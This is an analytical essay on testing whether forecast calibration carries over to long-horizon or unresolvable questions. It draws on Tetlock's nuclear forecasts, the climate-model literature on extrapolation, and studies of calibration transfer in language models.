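Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people compound risk over time by extending each person's five-year forecast to 10 and 25 years and comparing the results with that person's own answers. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. The actual answers differed from the compounded values by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple sums of the five-year forecasts by 10. Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more gave long-range forecasts below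 the compounded values. The proliferation experts' answers were closest to the compounded values.

A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk should give a lower long-range probability than the constant-risk formula does, although such low forecasts are usually attributed to people sticking too closely to their first number. Suppose 10% of a group of countries change their borders within five years. If they all face the same constant risk, 65% will have done so within fifty years. If half face no risk and the other half face a 20% risk in each five-year period, the figure is 45%. After ten years, the two cases are only one percentage point apart, at 19% and 18%.

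The 1997 participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with the probabilities obtained by compounding the average ten-year forecast.

| Horizon | Experts' answer | Experts, compounded | Others' answer | Others, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
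| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' average forecasts are close to what a constant risk would imply, while the others' rise much more slowly. This is only a rough comparison, since compounding each person's forecast separately would give lower averages. The others' forecasts may still be coherent. For example, someone who thinks there is a 43% chance that the risk is 30% per decade, and a 57% chance that it is zero, should forecast 13% for ten years and 42% for a hundred.

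Tetlock and colleagues ask whether the people who forecast better over 10 and 25 years deserve more trust at 50 and 100 years. One side in the debate they describe argues that giving top forecasters no extra weight would require certainty that an abrupt break has made their record completely uninformative. That seems right, but it leaves open how much extra weight they deserve. Here the weighting barely matters, because the experts and the others converged on nearly the same long-range forecasts. Any weighting of the two groups gives 29–30% for 50 years and 40–42% for 100.

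Even if the forecasts had diverged, the record on nuclear war would have been weak evidence of skill. The experts scored better because they gave lower probabilities and no nuclear war happened. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. The experts' success on proliferation is better evidence of skill, but it concerns a different question.

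### Intermediate milestones

Another approach replaces part of a long question with a shorter one that will resolve sooner. For a milestone M,

P(Y) = P(M) × P(Y | M) + P(not M) × P(Y | not M)

Once the milestone resolves, its outcome is a check on P(M). A forecaster can then move to the probability conditional on that outcome, but that probability remains unchecked.

Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. The first thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second reverses these numbers. North Korea survived, so the second person did much better on that milestone. But it tested a bomb in 2006, which the first person had thought likely if the state survived. Anyone who used the milestone to choose between them would have trusted the wrong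 person about the bomb. Milestones are more useful when other evidence supports their link to the final outcome, as it might for a population forecast built up decade by decade from births and deaths.

### AI forecasters

Results for AI forecasters start at much shorter horizons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets on a benchmark called Prophet Arena. The shortest horizon band covers the last three hours before an event resolves. Both the models and the markets generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was best close to resolution because it absorbed breaking news faster. Unless every band contains the same events, these results mix the effect of horizon with differences between questions, as the pooled PredictionBook data did.

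Changes in the share of questions that resolve yes could mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the prediction site Polymarket, warns that a constant base-rate forecast can score well when most answers go the same way. It also notes that a difference in Brier score between categories of question need not reflect a difference in calibration. The same applies to differences between horizons. For example, a model might score 0.15 on one-month questions, 40% of which resolve yes, and 0.09 on one-year questions, 10% of which do. The lower score would make it seem better at the longer horizon. But always giving the base rate would score 0.24 on the first set and 0.09 on the second, so the model does better than the base rate at one month and only matches it at one year.

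AI forecasters also change faster than long-horizon questions resolve. When ForecastBench's three-year forecasts from July 2024 resolve in 2027, they will measure models from 2024. A model released this year can't yet have a record of genuine one-year forecasts. Its developers could test it on older questions, whose answers may have leaked, or assume that its calibration changes with horizon as its predecessors' did.

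## From weather forecasts to century-scale climate projections

A weather service that forecasts rain for tomorrow finds out tomorrow whether it was right. *Verification of regional model trends*, by van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, describes how services also check a new model before they use it, by re-forecasting a past period and verifying that the probabilities were calibrated. Nobody can do this for the climate of 2100, which depends on carbon dioxide concentrations higher than any in the instrumental record.

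In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) describe climate projection as a problem of extrapolation, while weather forecasting is closer to interpolation. They add that scientists replace a climate model long before its projections can be checked. Developers do the same with AI forecasters. But climate scientists know far more than most long-range forecasters about the process they are extrapolating.

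### Forecasts and projections

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere today and calculates what follows. Small errors in those measurements grow, so no one can say months ahead whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day. A climate projection estimates the distribution of weather under assumed conditions, which can be easier than forecasting the weather on a particular day. Anyone can predict that next July in Montreal will be warmer than next January, because the city gets more sunlight in July. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere also changes the energy balance, but the effects are harder to calculate.

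The assumed conditions include future emissions, so a projection is a conditional forecast. Stainforth and colleagues compare this to the risk of drowning, which depends on where a person chooses to swim. If emissions take a different path, the projection's physics may still have been right, but the projection resembles a Metaculus question whose condition turned out to be false.

Starting conditions still affect regional averages. Stainforth and colleagues ran one model 49 times from different starting states, and average winter rainfall around the Mediterranean over eight years varied by about 17 percentage points between runs. A single decade of observations is therefore a noisy test of a rainfall projection, even if the model is perfect.

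### Shared physics

The argument for transfer begins with processes that affect both weather and climate. Clouds form and dissolve within hours, but they also affect how much the planet warms. If a model gets clouds wrong in tomorrow's forecast, that is a reason to distrust its projection of clouds in 2100.

Palmer's *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate* describes a climate model, some versions of which warmed far more than others when carbon dioxide doubled. The versions that warmed most were those where clouds mixed with little of the surrounding air. Weather forecasters can test such a low level of mixing within hours. When they cut the mixing to a fifth in a forecasting model and started it from the observed weather, its temperatures were immediately out of balance. This result counts against the versions with extreme warming, although the forecasters used a different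 model.

Palmer also distinguishes the spread between climate models from errors that all the models share. Comparing the models with each other shows the spread but doesn't expose shared errors. A seasonal forecast can expose them, because we can compare it with the actual weather once the season is over.

### Calibrating projections with seasonal forecasts

Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, in *Toward seamless prediction* (2008), proposed using this information to correct climate projections. For dry winters in one region, the procedure works as follows:

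1. Define a dry winter as one in the driest third of recent winters.
2. Use the model to re-forecast past winters from their starting conditions, and record the probability it gives to a dry winter each time.
3. Plot how often dry winters followed each forecast probability, and fit a straight line.
4. Run the model under future greenhouse gas concentrations to get a projected probability of a dry winter.
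5. Replace that probability with the frequency that the line gives for it.

Since a third of recent winters are dry by definition, the line passes through one third on both axes. If its slope is b, a projected probability p becomes

corrected probability = 1/3 + b × (p − 1/3)

A slope of 1 means the seasonal forecasts were calibrated, and a slope of 0 means their probabilities were unrelated to what happened. The table applies the formula to a projected probability of 70%.

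| Slope for the seasonal forecasts | Corrected projection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 43% |
| 0 | 33% |

Palmer's example is dry winters in northern Europe. Climate models gave strong probabilities for them, but the seasonal forecasts were unreliable, so he discounts the projections. Such corrections could affect expensive decisions. Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Climate-Change Projections of Precipitation*, ask whether two dry winters in a row in southern England meant the country needed a national water grid.

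The size of the correction varies greatly between regions. In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) graded 30 years of re-forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts from 1 to 5, based on the slope and its uncertainty. They found examples of every grade, and forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe did exceptionally badly.

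Under the proposal, reliable seasonal forecasts are necessary but not sufficient for reliable projections. Good seasonal forecasts provide little evidence that a model simulates ice sheets well, because ice sheets change too slowly to affect next winter's weather.

The corrections may also be unnecessary. They pull every projection toward one third, the frequency of dry winters in the old climate. Suppose the true frequency late this century will be 70%, and the model projects exactly that. If its seasonal forecasts were poor only because they started from bad measurements of the ocean, the correction would make an accurate projection wrong. Whether the method works therefore depends on why the seasonal forecasts failed, which the slope doesn't show.

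### Models outside their tested range

Stainforth and colleagues reject using observations to calibrate or weight complex climate models in order to produce probabilities for the real world. They argue that even a system known to be reliable for the twentieth century could not be shown to be reliable for the twenty-first. Daily forecasts let modellers check and correct a model's fast processes, but not slow ones such as changes in the deep ocean and the carbon cycle. In 2007, many models left out some of these slow processes. Stainforth and colleagues compare the danger to that facing a driver who has lived only in Spain and visits South Africa. He might expect different speed limits but not think to ask which side of the road people drive on.

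They object mainly to detailed regional projections. They accept that human-caused climate change is well documented, and they have more confidence in projections of global average temperature, partly because much simpler calculations of the Earth's energy balance give consistent results.

Regional results can vary widely. When Stainforth and colleagues doubled carbon dioxide in 408 versions of one model, the change in Mediterranean winter rainfall ranged from −28% to +20%. The share of versions that produce a given result can't be treated as its probability, because that share depends on arbitrary choices. For example, one setting in the model is the speed at which ice falls through clouds, but a programmer could equally well specify the inverse, how long the ice stays up. Suppose the speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit. If we sample speeds evenly, 67% of the versions have a speed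 above 1. If we sample times evenly over the same range, only 33% do, although both samples cover the same set of possible models.

Stainforth and colleagues also don't think scientists can fix this by giving more weight to models that match recent observations. If one model misses an observed average by five standard errors and another by seven, they would call both unrealistic rather than prefer the first. They recommend reporting the range of results as a *lower* bound on the uncertainty, because further model versions would probably widen it. The range is therefore much weaker than the worst-case bounds from partial identification, which must contain the truth if their assumptions hold.

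Steele and Werndl answer part of this objection in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). Stainforth and colleagues had said that past climate data can't confirm a model because those data had already guided its development. Steele and Werndl reply that in Bayesian reasoning the same data can both set a model's unknown values and support one model over another, as long as nobody counts the data twice. In one of their examples, scientists compared models that included both natural and human influences on climate with models that included only human ones. The same temperature records supported the models with both influences and narrowed the estimated effect of *aerosols*, small particles in the air that mostly cool the planet.

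This reply justifies using old data to compare models of the past. Steele and Werndl treat the relevance of past data to the future as a separate question, and the dispute over 2100 depends on the answer to it.

### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 2009 that various kinds of fit between climate models' output and observations help confirm the models. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that a good fit can confirm only that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Climate models simplify so much that they are known to be false as complete descriptions of the climate. If people think that observations have confirmed "the model", they may trust all its results, including those that its simplifications make unreliable.

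Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it there are very likely to achieve that purpose. Her example is a model that predicts whether a hurricane will push the sea above a hazardous level within 48 hours. The context includes trained forecasters, their usual method, working computers and a climate like today's. A perfect record in that context doesn't establish that the model would be adequate in a much warmer climate.

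In the terms used earlier for causal diagrams, Parker asks whether the record and the target differ in any way that matters to this purpose. Her view allows transfer but requires a separate argument for each use. Some climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables. The opposite approach, sometimes called "model democracy", gives every state-of-the-art model equal weight.

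The same view applies to a forecaster's track record. A claim such as "her probabilities are good enough to rank next year's political risks" is narrower and easier to defend than "she is well calibrated", which leaves out the purpose and context.

### Letting one model play the real world

There are no observations from 2100, so researchers sometimes use one model's simulated future in their place and test whether a method can recover it from another model. Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested the seasonal correction this way, using one Japanese model of the atmosphere at two resolutions. The version with a 20-kilometre grid represented the real world, and the version with a 180-kilometre grid made the forecasts.

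The study ran the coarse and fine versions of the model for 1979–2003 and 2075–2099, then compared the coarse version's seasonal forecasts for the earlier period with the fine version's simulated weather. The correction helped most with dry summers around the Mediterranean. The coarse version had projected far too many of them, and the correction cut its error by 34%.

The test favored the method. For each region, Matsueda and colleagues chose the correction strength, from none to full, that brought the projection closest to the simulated truth. Because they could choose no correction, the method could never increase the error. No one could choose the strength this way for a projection of the real 2100, because its climate is not yet known.

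The chosen strengths are more informative. In summer, the best strength was more than half of a full correction in most regions. If the error grows about equally on either side of the best strength, a full correction would have beaten no correction there, even without using the answer to choose the strength. The results were weaker in winter, and no correction was best for eastern North America and the Amazon, where seasonal forecasts were already fairly reliable.

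Both versions also used the same sea temperatures and came from the same family of models. The test therefore covered fast atmospheric processes but not the ocean. It could not have detected an error common to both versions, although finding shared errors was a main reason for using seasonal forecasts.

Another approach is to estimate the correction from a long climate record. O'Reilly (2020) took three calibration methods used in shorter-range forecasting and fitted them to European observations from 1920 to 2016, for use on projections of the next 40 to 50 years. This covers slower changes than seasonal forecasts do, but it assumes that the model's errors over the past century will continue as the climate warms.

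### How old projections turned out

Some projections are now old enough to check against the real climate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global average temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed.

The other projections could have missed even with the right physics, because a modeller in 1980 also had to guess future emissions. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 1.2 watts per square metre and projected 0.6 °C of warming. If forcing actually rose by 0.9 and the world warmed by 0.45 °C, the projection was a third too high, but the projected and actual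 warming per unit of forcing were the same, at 0.5 °C per watt per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

This is among the best evidence for long-range extrapolation, because the models projected warming that had not yet happened and most of the projections were about right. It supports the conditional claim that if forcing rises by a given amount, the world will warm by the amount projected. Someone planning a sea wall also needs to know what emissions will be, and the adjustment removes errors in predicting emissions from the evaluation.

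The 17 projections were also not independent tests, because all of them were checked against the same few decades of warming. The study evaluated best estimates, not stated probabilities, so it didn't measure calibration. It covered global temperature, for which Stainforth and colleagues already had the most confidence, and gives little reason to trust a projection of Mediterranean rainfall.

### Emergent constraints

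An *emergent constraint* uses a pattern across many climate models to estimate a future quantity from one measurable today. Suppose that in every model, the snow cover lost per degree of warming over the next century is about 0.9 times the loss per degree in an ordinary spring. If satellites show a spring loss of 10% per degree, the constraint predicts a future loss of about 9% per degree, even if the models' own projections vary widely.

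Stainforth and colleagues describe a similar method, which uses a relationship across models to turn an estimate of global warming into one of regional warming. They say that it assumes the relationship reflects a physical mechanism and will hold in an altered climate. Such a relationship may also arise by chance. If researchers try 100 unrelated measurements, about five will show a "significant" relationship with future warming.

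A pattern found in one generation of climate models can be tested on the next, which played no part in finding it. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) tested eleven published constraints on how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Most of the constraints came from the CMIP5 generation of models, and the test applied them to the next generation, CMIP6. Nearly all the relationships became weaker, many of them much weaker, and the resulting ranges of warming were 51% wider on average.

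Many of these constraints had plausible physical explanations, but that was not enough for them to hold up. A relationship that holds up in a new generation of models deserves more trust, but it could still fail in the real climate if both generations share an error.

### Machine-learned weather models

Most weather models calculate the motion of the air from physical equations. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the weather directly from decades of past data. These networks have excellent track records in today's climate, and researchers can give them simulated weather from a different climate. This allows an unusually clean test of whether a good track record holds under new conditions.

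Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested three such networks on weather from a simulated pre-industrial climate and from one 2.9 °C warmer than the present. The networks still made skilful forecasts for the following days. But two of the three drifted too cold in the warmer climate and two drifted too warm in the pre-industrial one, in both cases toward the climate in their training data. A small drift in a week's forecast could become a serious error in a simulation that runs for decades.

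NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues presented in 2024, combines physical equations for large-scale air motion with a neural network for processes such as clouds. When the researchers raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 °C, the model's response shared some features with that of conventional climate models, but at 4 °C it departed from what the researchers expected. Using known physics in part of the model evidently didn't guarantee that the learned part would extrapolate.

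In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from an AI weather model's training data, then tested its forecasts of category 5 storms. The model forecast ordinary global weather about as accurately as before, but it couldn't forecast those storms accurately, and its overall accuracy would not have revealed the failure.

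The network kept some skill at forecasting strong storms in one ocean basin when its training data excluded strong storms from that basin alone, because it could apply what it had learned about strong storms elsewhere. It could at least partly handle a new combination of familiar conditions, but not an intensity absent from its training data. If forecasters are similar, a record from many countries may help with a country they have never forecast, but do little for an event larger than any in the record.

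### What other forecasters would need

Several advantages make climate projection's extrapolations easier to defend. The conservation of energy will hold in 2100, and it limits how the planet can respond. Such outside knowledge can substitute for overlap because it comes from physics, not from the forecasting record. Scientists also have long re-forecasts of past weather and can measure intermediate steps, such as the heat entering the ocean, decades before the final outcome. Several research centres build separate models, although Stainforth and colleagues warn that these are far from independent because their builders read the same textbooks, exchange results and face the same limits on computing power.

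Demographers come closest to having these advantages. Next year's population equals this year's plus births and immigration, minus deaths and emigration, and everyone who will be 80 in 2100 has already been born. But the rates that go into this calculation are uncertain, because no law of nature determines, for example, how many children people will want in 2080.

A forecaster of wars or political collapse has long histories to study but no comparable conservation law. She can consult other forecasters, but they have usually read the same news. Operators of an AI guardrail face similar limits. They can re-run old cases and use several models, but models trained on much the same text may share errors, as climate models do. The guardrail's designers also assume that past causal mechanisms carry over to future events, an assumption that even climate scientists have trouble defending for clouds.

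## Testing transfer on held-out questions

Sun and Hassanzadeh's team removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data to test it on storms unlike any in that data. Forecasters can run a similar test by treating some resolved questions as unresolvable, adjusting their forecasts using only the rest, and then checking them against the hidden answers. Climate scientists do something similar when they use one model's output in place of real-world observations, but the test on forecasting questions uses real outcomes.

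Testing transfer requires hiding the answers to a whole kind of question. An ordinary test hides answers at random, so the hidden and visible questions have the same mix of kinds and transfer isn't tested. In the running example, an analyst who hid the answers to all B questions would recalibrate the flat 70% forecaster to 80%, the rate for A. But only 40% of B came true, so the correction would have increased the error on B from 30 points to 40.

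### Building the test

1. Choose a feature that sets the unresolvable questions apart, such as their horizon.
2. Split the resolved questions along that feature. Hide the answers on the side that looks more like the unresolvable questions.
3. Measure how far apart the two sides are.
4. Fit a correction on the visible side, and write down the calibration error it should leave on the hidden side.
5. Reveal the hidden answers and compare the calibration error with and without the correction.
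6. Repeat with wider gaps between the two sides.
7. Report the uncertainty by groups of related questions.

| Feature | Visible questions | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Due within three months | Due after one to two years |
| Available data | A long series of past values | No past series |
| Topic | Elections and economics | Technology |
| Difficulty | Forecasters agree | Forecasters disagree |
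| Cost of checking | A public database gives the answer | Someone had to pay for an audit |

To compare the simulated gap with the real one, the analyst can train one classifier to tell visible questions from hidden ones and another to tell resolved questions from truly unresolvable ones. If the first is right 70% of the time and the second 99%, the simulated gap is much smaller than the real one. If both are always right, their accuracy can't show which gap is larger, and she has to compare the questions' features directly, such as how many years ahead they look.

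The comparison in step 5 needs two reference points. One is the same type of correction fitted on answers to hidden questions, which shows how much it could have achieved. The other is a constant forecast at the visible questions' base rate. If the hidden questions have the same base rate, this forecast is perfectly calibrated on them without any skill.

Related questions tend to fail together. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. If n questions fall into groups of m, and answers within a group have correlation r, they are worth roughly

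n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. With 500 hidden questions in ten groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 85. The standard error of a 70% frequency is then 5 percentage points instead of 2.

For a horizon split, the model should make all its forecasts on one date, using only information available then. The analyst fits the correction on questions that resolve within three months of that date and tests it on questions that resolve a year or two later. She then repeats this from other dates, far enough apart that no single election affects every test. Paleka and colleagues point out that changing only when questions resolve is not enough. They also warn that training a model on questions sorted by date teaches it to predict only over short horizons, because it has already learned from recent events when it reaches each question.

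Dillon's PredictionBook lines show roughly what a horizon test might find for human forecasters. For a 70% forecast more than five years ahead, his correction for horizons under a year would have removed only 6 of the 21 points of error.

### Increasing the shift step by step

In an early large test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on distorted copies. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Distortion doesn't change what a photograph shows, so they knew the right answer at every level.

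Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, gave low calibration error when the distortion was slight, but the error rose considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated under strong distortion, and most of their advantage came from the first five networks.

In the same study, Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on images with no right answer. For example, they gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, none of whose labels applied. Calibration is undefined for such images, so they could report only how confident the networks were. Ensembles had been the best calibrated method under strong distortion, but temperature scaling produced the least confident answers on the house numbers.

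### From easy questions to hard ones

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. They took a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words and digits of its final answer, then corrected that confidence with *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls as the original confidence rises. The table shows expected calibration error. The third column is the error before correction plus the change they reported.

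| Model and direction | No correction | Correction from the other set | Correction from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy to hard | 62% | 41% | 6% |
| Llama, hard to easy | 17% | 36% | 6% |
| Qwen, easy to hard | 30% | 26% | 8% |
| Qwen, hard to easy | 6% | 30% | 2% |

Corrections learned on easy problems reduced calibration error on hard ones but left most of it, while corrections learned on hard problems made calibration on easy ones much worse. The Llama figures suggest that this happened because confidence barely changed with difficulty. Llama's average confidence was about 99% on the easy set and 97% on the hard set, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. A correction learned on one set therefore moved confidence on the other to roughly the first set's accuracy.

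Ma and colleagues also kept the problems the same and changed the model. When they applied a correction learned from Qwen on the easy problems to Llama, Llama's error on those problems rose from about 17% to 62%. Good calibration on familiar questions may therefore not carry over to a new forecaster, which matters when developers replace AI models every few months.

Two sets of problems can differ in more than difficulty, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) isolated difficulty with a test called LifeEval. The researchers told a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supplied the true probability, so the researchers knew exactly how hard each question was.

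The eleven models' average confidence was 80.5% at the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%, and 34.2% at the 1-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%. An analyst who had seen only the 20-year results would have concluded that the models were 11.5 points too cautious. Adding 11.5 points to the 1-year answers would have increased their error from about 25 points to 36.

For each 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points among six ordinary chat models, but by under 2 points among five models built to reason before answering. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current systems.

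### From one subject to another

In an earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained a language model to estimate the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They trained one version only on trivia questions and another on trivia, arithmetic, programming and supplying the last word of a passage. They did not train either version on mathematics word problems.

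The table reports Brier scores and the *AUROC*, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than one it can't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
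| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions better than new trivia questions. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as it was after training on arithmetic, so its probabilities were probably on the wrong scale. On the last-word task, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low estimate and scored far worse than a constant 50% would have.

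The word problems are the best test of transfer because neither version was trained on them. Training on more tasks improved the ranking but changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Applying a correction for the first version's underconfidence to the second would have made the second more overconfident.

Several studies from 2026 found that calibration transferred partially, and less so as the test questions differed more from those used for calibration. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), recalibrating on answers from a different question set still reduced calibration error by an average of 13.9 points. The method transferred fairly well between a trivia set and a science set, but less well to or from a set with many questions about obscure people and things. Training on mathematics problems with *CALIBER* (2026)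 improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science questions. The paper treats a third test, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme shift. The most extreme shift in a study is usually the most relevant to unresolvable questions.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers trained to read a model's confidence from its internal activity. The classifiers worked on new datasets that needed similar reasoning, but the gains in calibration were inconsistent when they were transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The study limits its claims accordingly.

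Failed transfer can also make a system refuse to answer. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answers only when its uncertainty score passes a threshold chosen to limit errors. One model answered 69.5% of the questions on a test when the threshold was set on that test. When the threshold was set on a different multiple-choice test, it answered 28.8%, and two other models answered none. Refusing to answer is a fairly safe failure, but these thresholds came from a harder test than the one the models were answering. A threshold from an easier test might have let too many errors through.

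### Judging scientific evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It asked models to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. A model received up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that another experiment, whose result it had not been shown, would support the hypothesis.

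The questions came from three fields: the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between human genes and traits. For the transfer test, Igoe and colleagues trained a language model on two fields and tested it on the third. They compared the result with the untrained model and with one trained on all three fields. They then split the Brier score into three parts:

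Brier score ≈ miscalibration − separation + b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the same average squared gap as in the earlier two-part split. Separation measures how much the share of yes answers differs between groups of forecasts, so higher is better. The overall share of yes answers is b.

| Field held out | Miscalibration: untrained | Trained on other two | Trained on all | Separation: untrained | Trained on other two | Trained on all |
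|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Essential genes | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic links | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

Training on the other two fields gave the model between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three would have given, but almost none of the improvement in separation. Igoe and colleagues conclude that only calibration transfers.

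The calibration that transferred was still imperfect. The square roots of the middle miscalibration figures give typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of 15, 19 and 23 percentage points. The Brier scores in the held-out fields were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so the model clearly beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, in only one field.

The design also made calibration unusually easy to transfer. Exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may account for the transfer. A forecaster who knew nothing about biology could assign 50% to every hypothesis and be perfectly calibrated. By the paper's measure, that forecaster would have kept slightly more than 100% of the improvement in calibration. A model could achieve some of the same transfer by learning to keep its probabilities near 50%.

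If only 10% of hypotheses in the held-out field had been true, a constant forecast of 50% would have had a miscalibration of 0.16, worse than the untrained model in any of the three fields. The obvious next experiment is to give each field a different share of true hypotheses and hold out the field with the most unusual share. In the 2022 experiment, the model's accuracy did vary from task to task, which may explain why the arithmetic result was the reverse, with good ranking but poor calibration.

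Comparing the untrained models' calibration across fields provides another test. Claude Opus 5's average calibration gap was 8 points for genetic links and 33 for drug effects. Someone who had checked it only on genetic links would have greatly overestimated its reliability on drug effects, a neighbouring branch of biology.

Igoe and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole hypotheses, because a model's successive forecasts about one hypothesis are related. For drug effects, the interval for the share of the calibration improvement kept is 82% to 90%. The interval accounts for the choice of hypotheses within that field, but not the choice of field. The results for the other two fields fall well outside it, and results for a fourth field might as well.

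### What a failure or a success shows

These experiments supply several clear counterexamples to the claim that calibration carries over to every new kind of question. A failure doesn't show that transfer to a particular target is impossible, since the correction may have been unsuitable, the held-out group may have been small, or the split may have created a larger gap than the one that matters. The Llama result is strong evidence against carrying a correction from hard problems to easy ones, but only weak evidence against carrying a weather forecaster's record from May to June.

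Success is harder to interpret because every held-out question is resolvable. A forecaster's calibration may carry over to all questions, only to other resolvable questions, or hardly at all. Suppose these three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and a held-out test succeeds 95% of the time under either of the first two and 30% of the time under the third.

| Result | Carries over to all | Only to resolvable questions | Hardly at all |
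|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| One success | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Many independent successes | 33% | 67% | Near 0% |
| One failure instead | 3% | 6% | 90% |

Successes on held-out questions can raise the probability that calibration transfers generally from 20% to at most 33%, because they are just as likely if calibration transfers only to other resolvable questions. A single failure lowers that probability to 3%.

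A defender of the method could reply that forecasts go wrong because the horizon is long, the data are thin or the subject is new, not because the question is unresolvable. Resolved questions also vary in all these ways, so if calibration has held despite large changes in each of them, the second hypothesis starts to look contrived. This is a good reply because it gives a reason to lower that hypothesis's prior probability, which the test results alone cannot do.

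We can quantify this reply by treating the real gap as one more split. Suppose an analyst has tried K splits and the real gap is exchangeable with them, so it is no more likely than any of them to produce the largest error. The chance that its error is larger than all K others is then at most 1 / (K + 1). This bound is 25% for the three biological fields, and lowering it to 5% takes 19 splits.

Analysts choose splits for which they have answers, so the gap between resolvable and unresolvable questions is probably wider than the gap in most of their tests. Unresolvable questions may also combine several difficulties. Suppose a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 68% of the time at long horizons with good data, 67% at short horizons with thin data, and 45% at long horizons with thin data. Testing horizon and data separately would miss most of the error, so the analyst would need to hold out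 the questions that have both problems.

When questions go unresolved only because of cost, resolving a random sample of them can directly test whether calibration carries over. For the question about 2126, the longest-range test available from Tetlock's study would hold out its 25-year forecasts and check whether calibration on shorter ones extends to them. Even complete success would leave the remaining 75 years untested.
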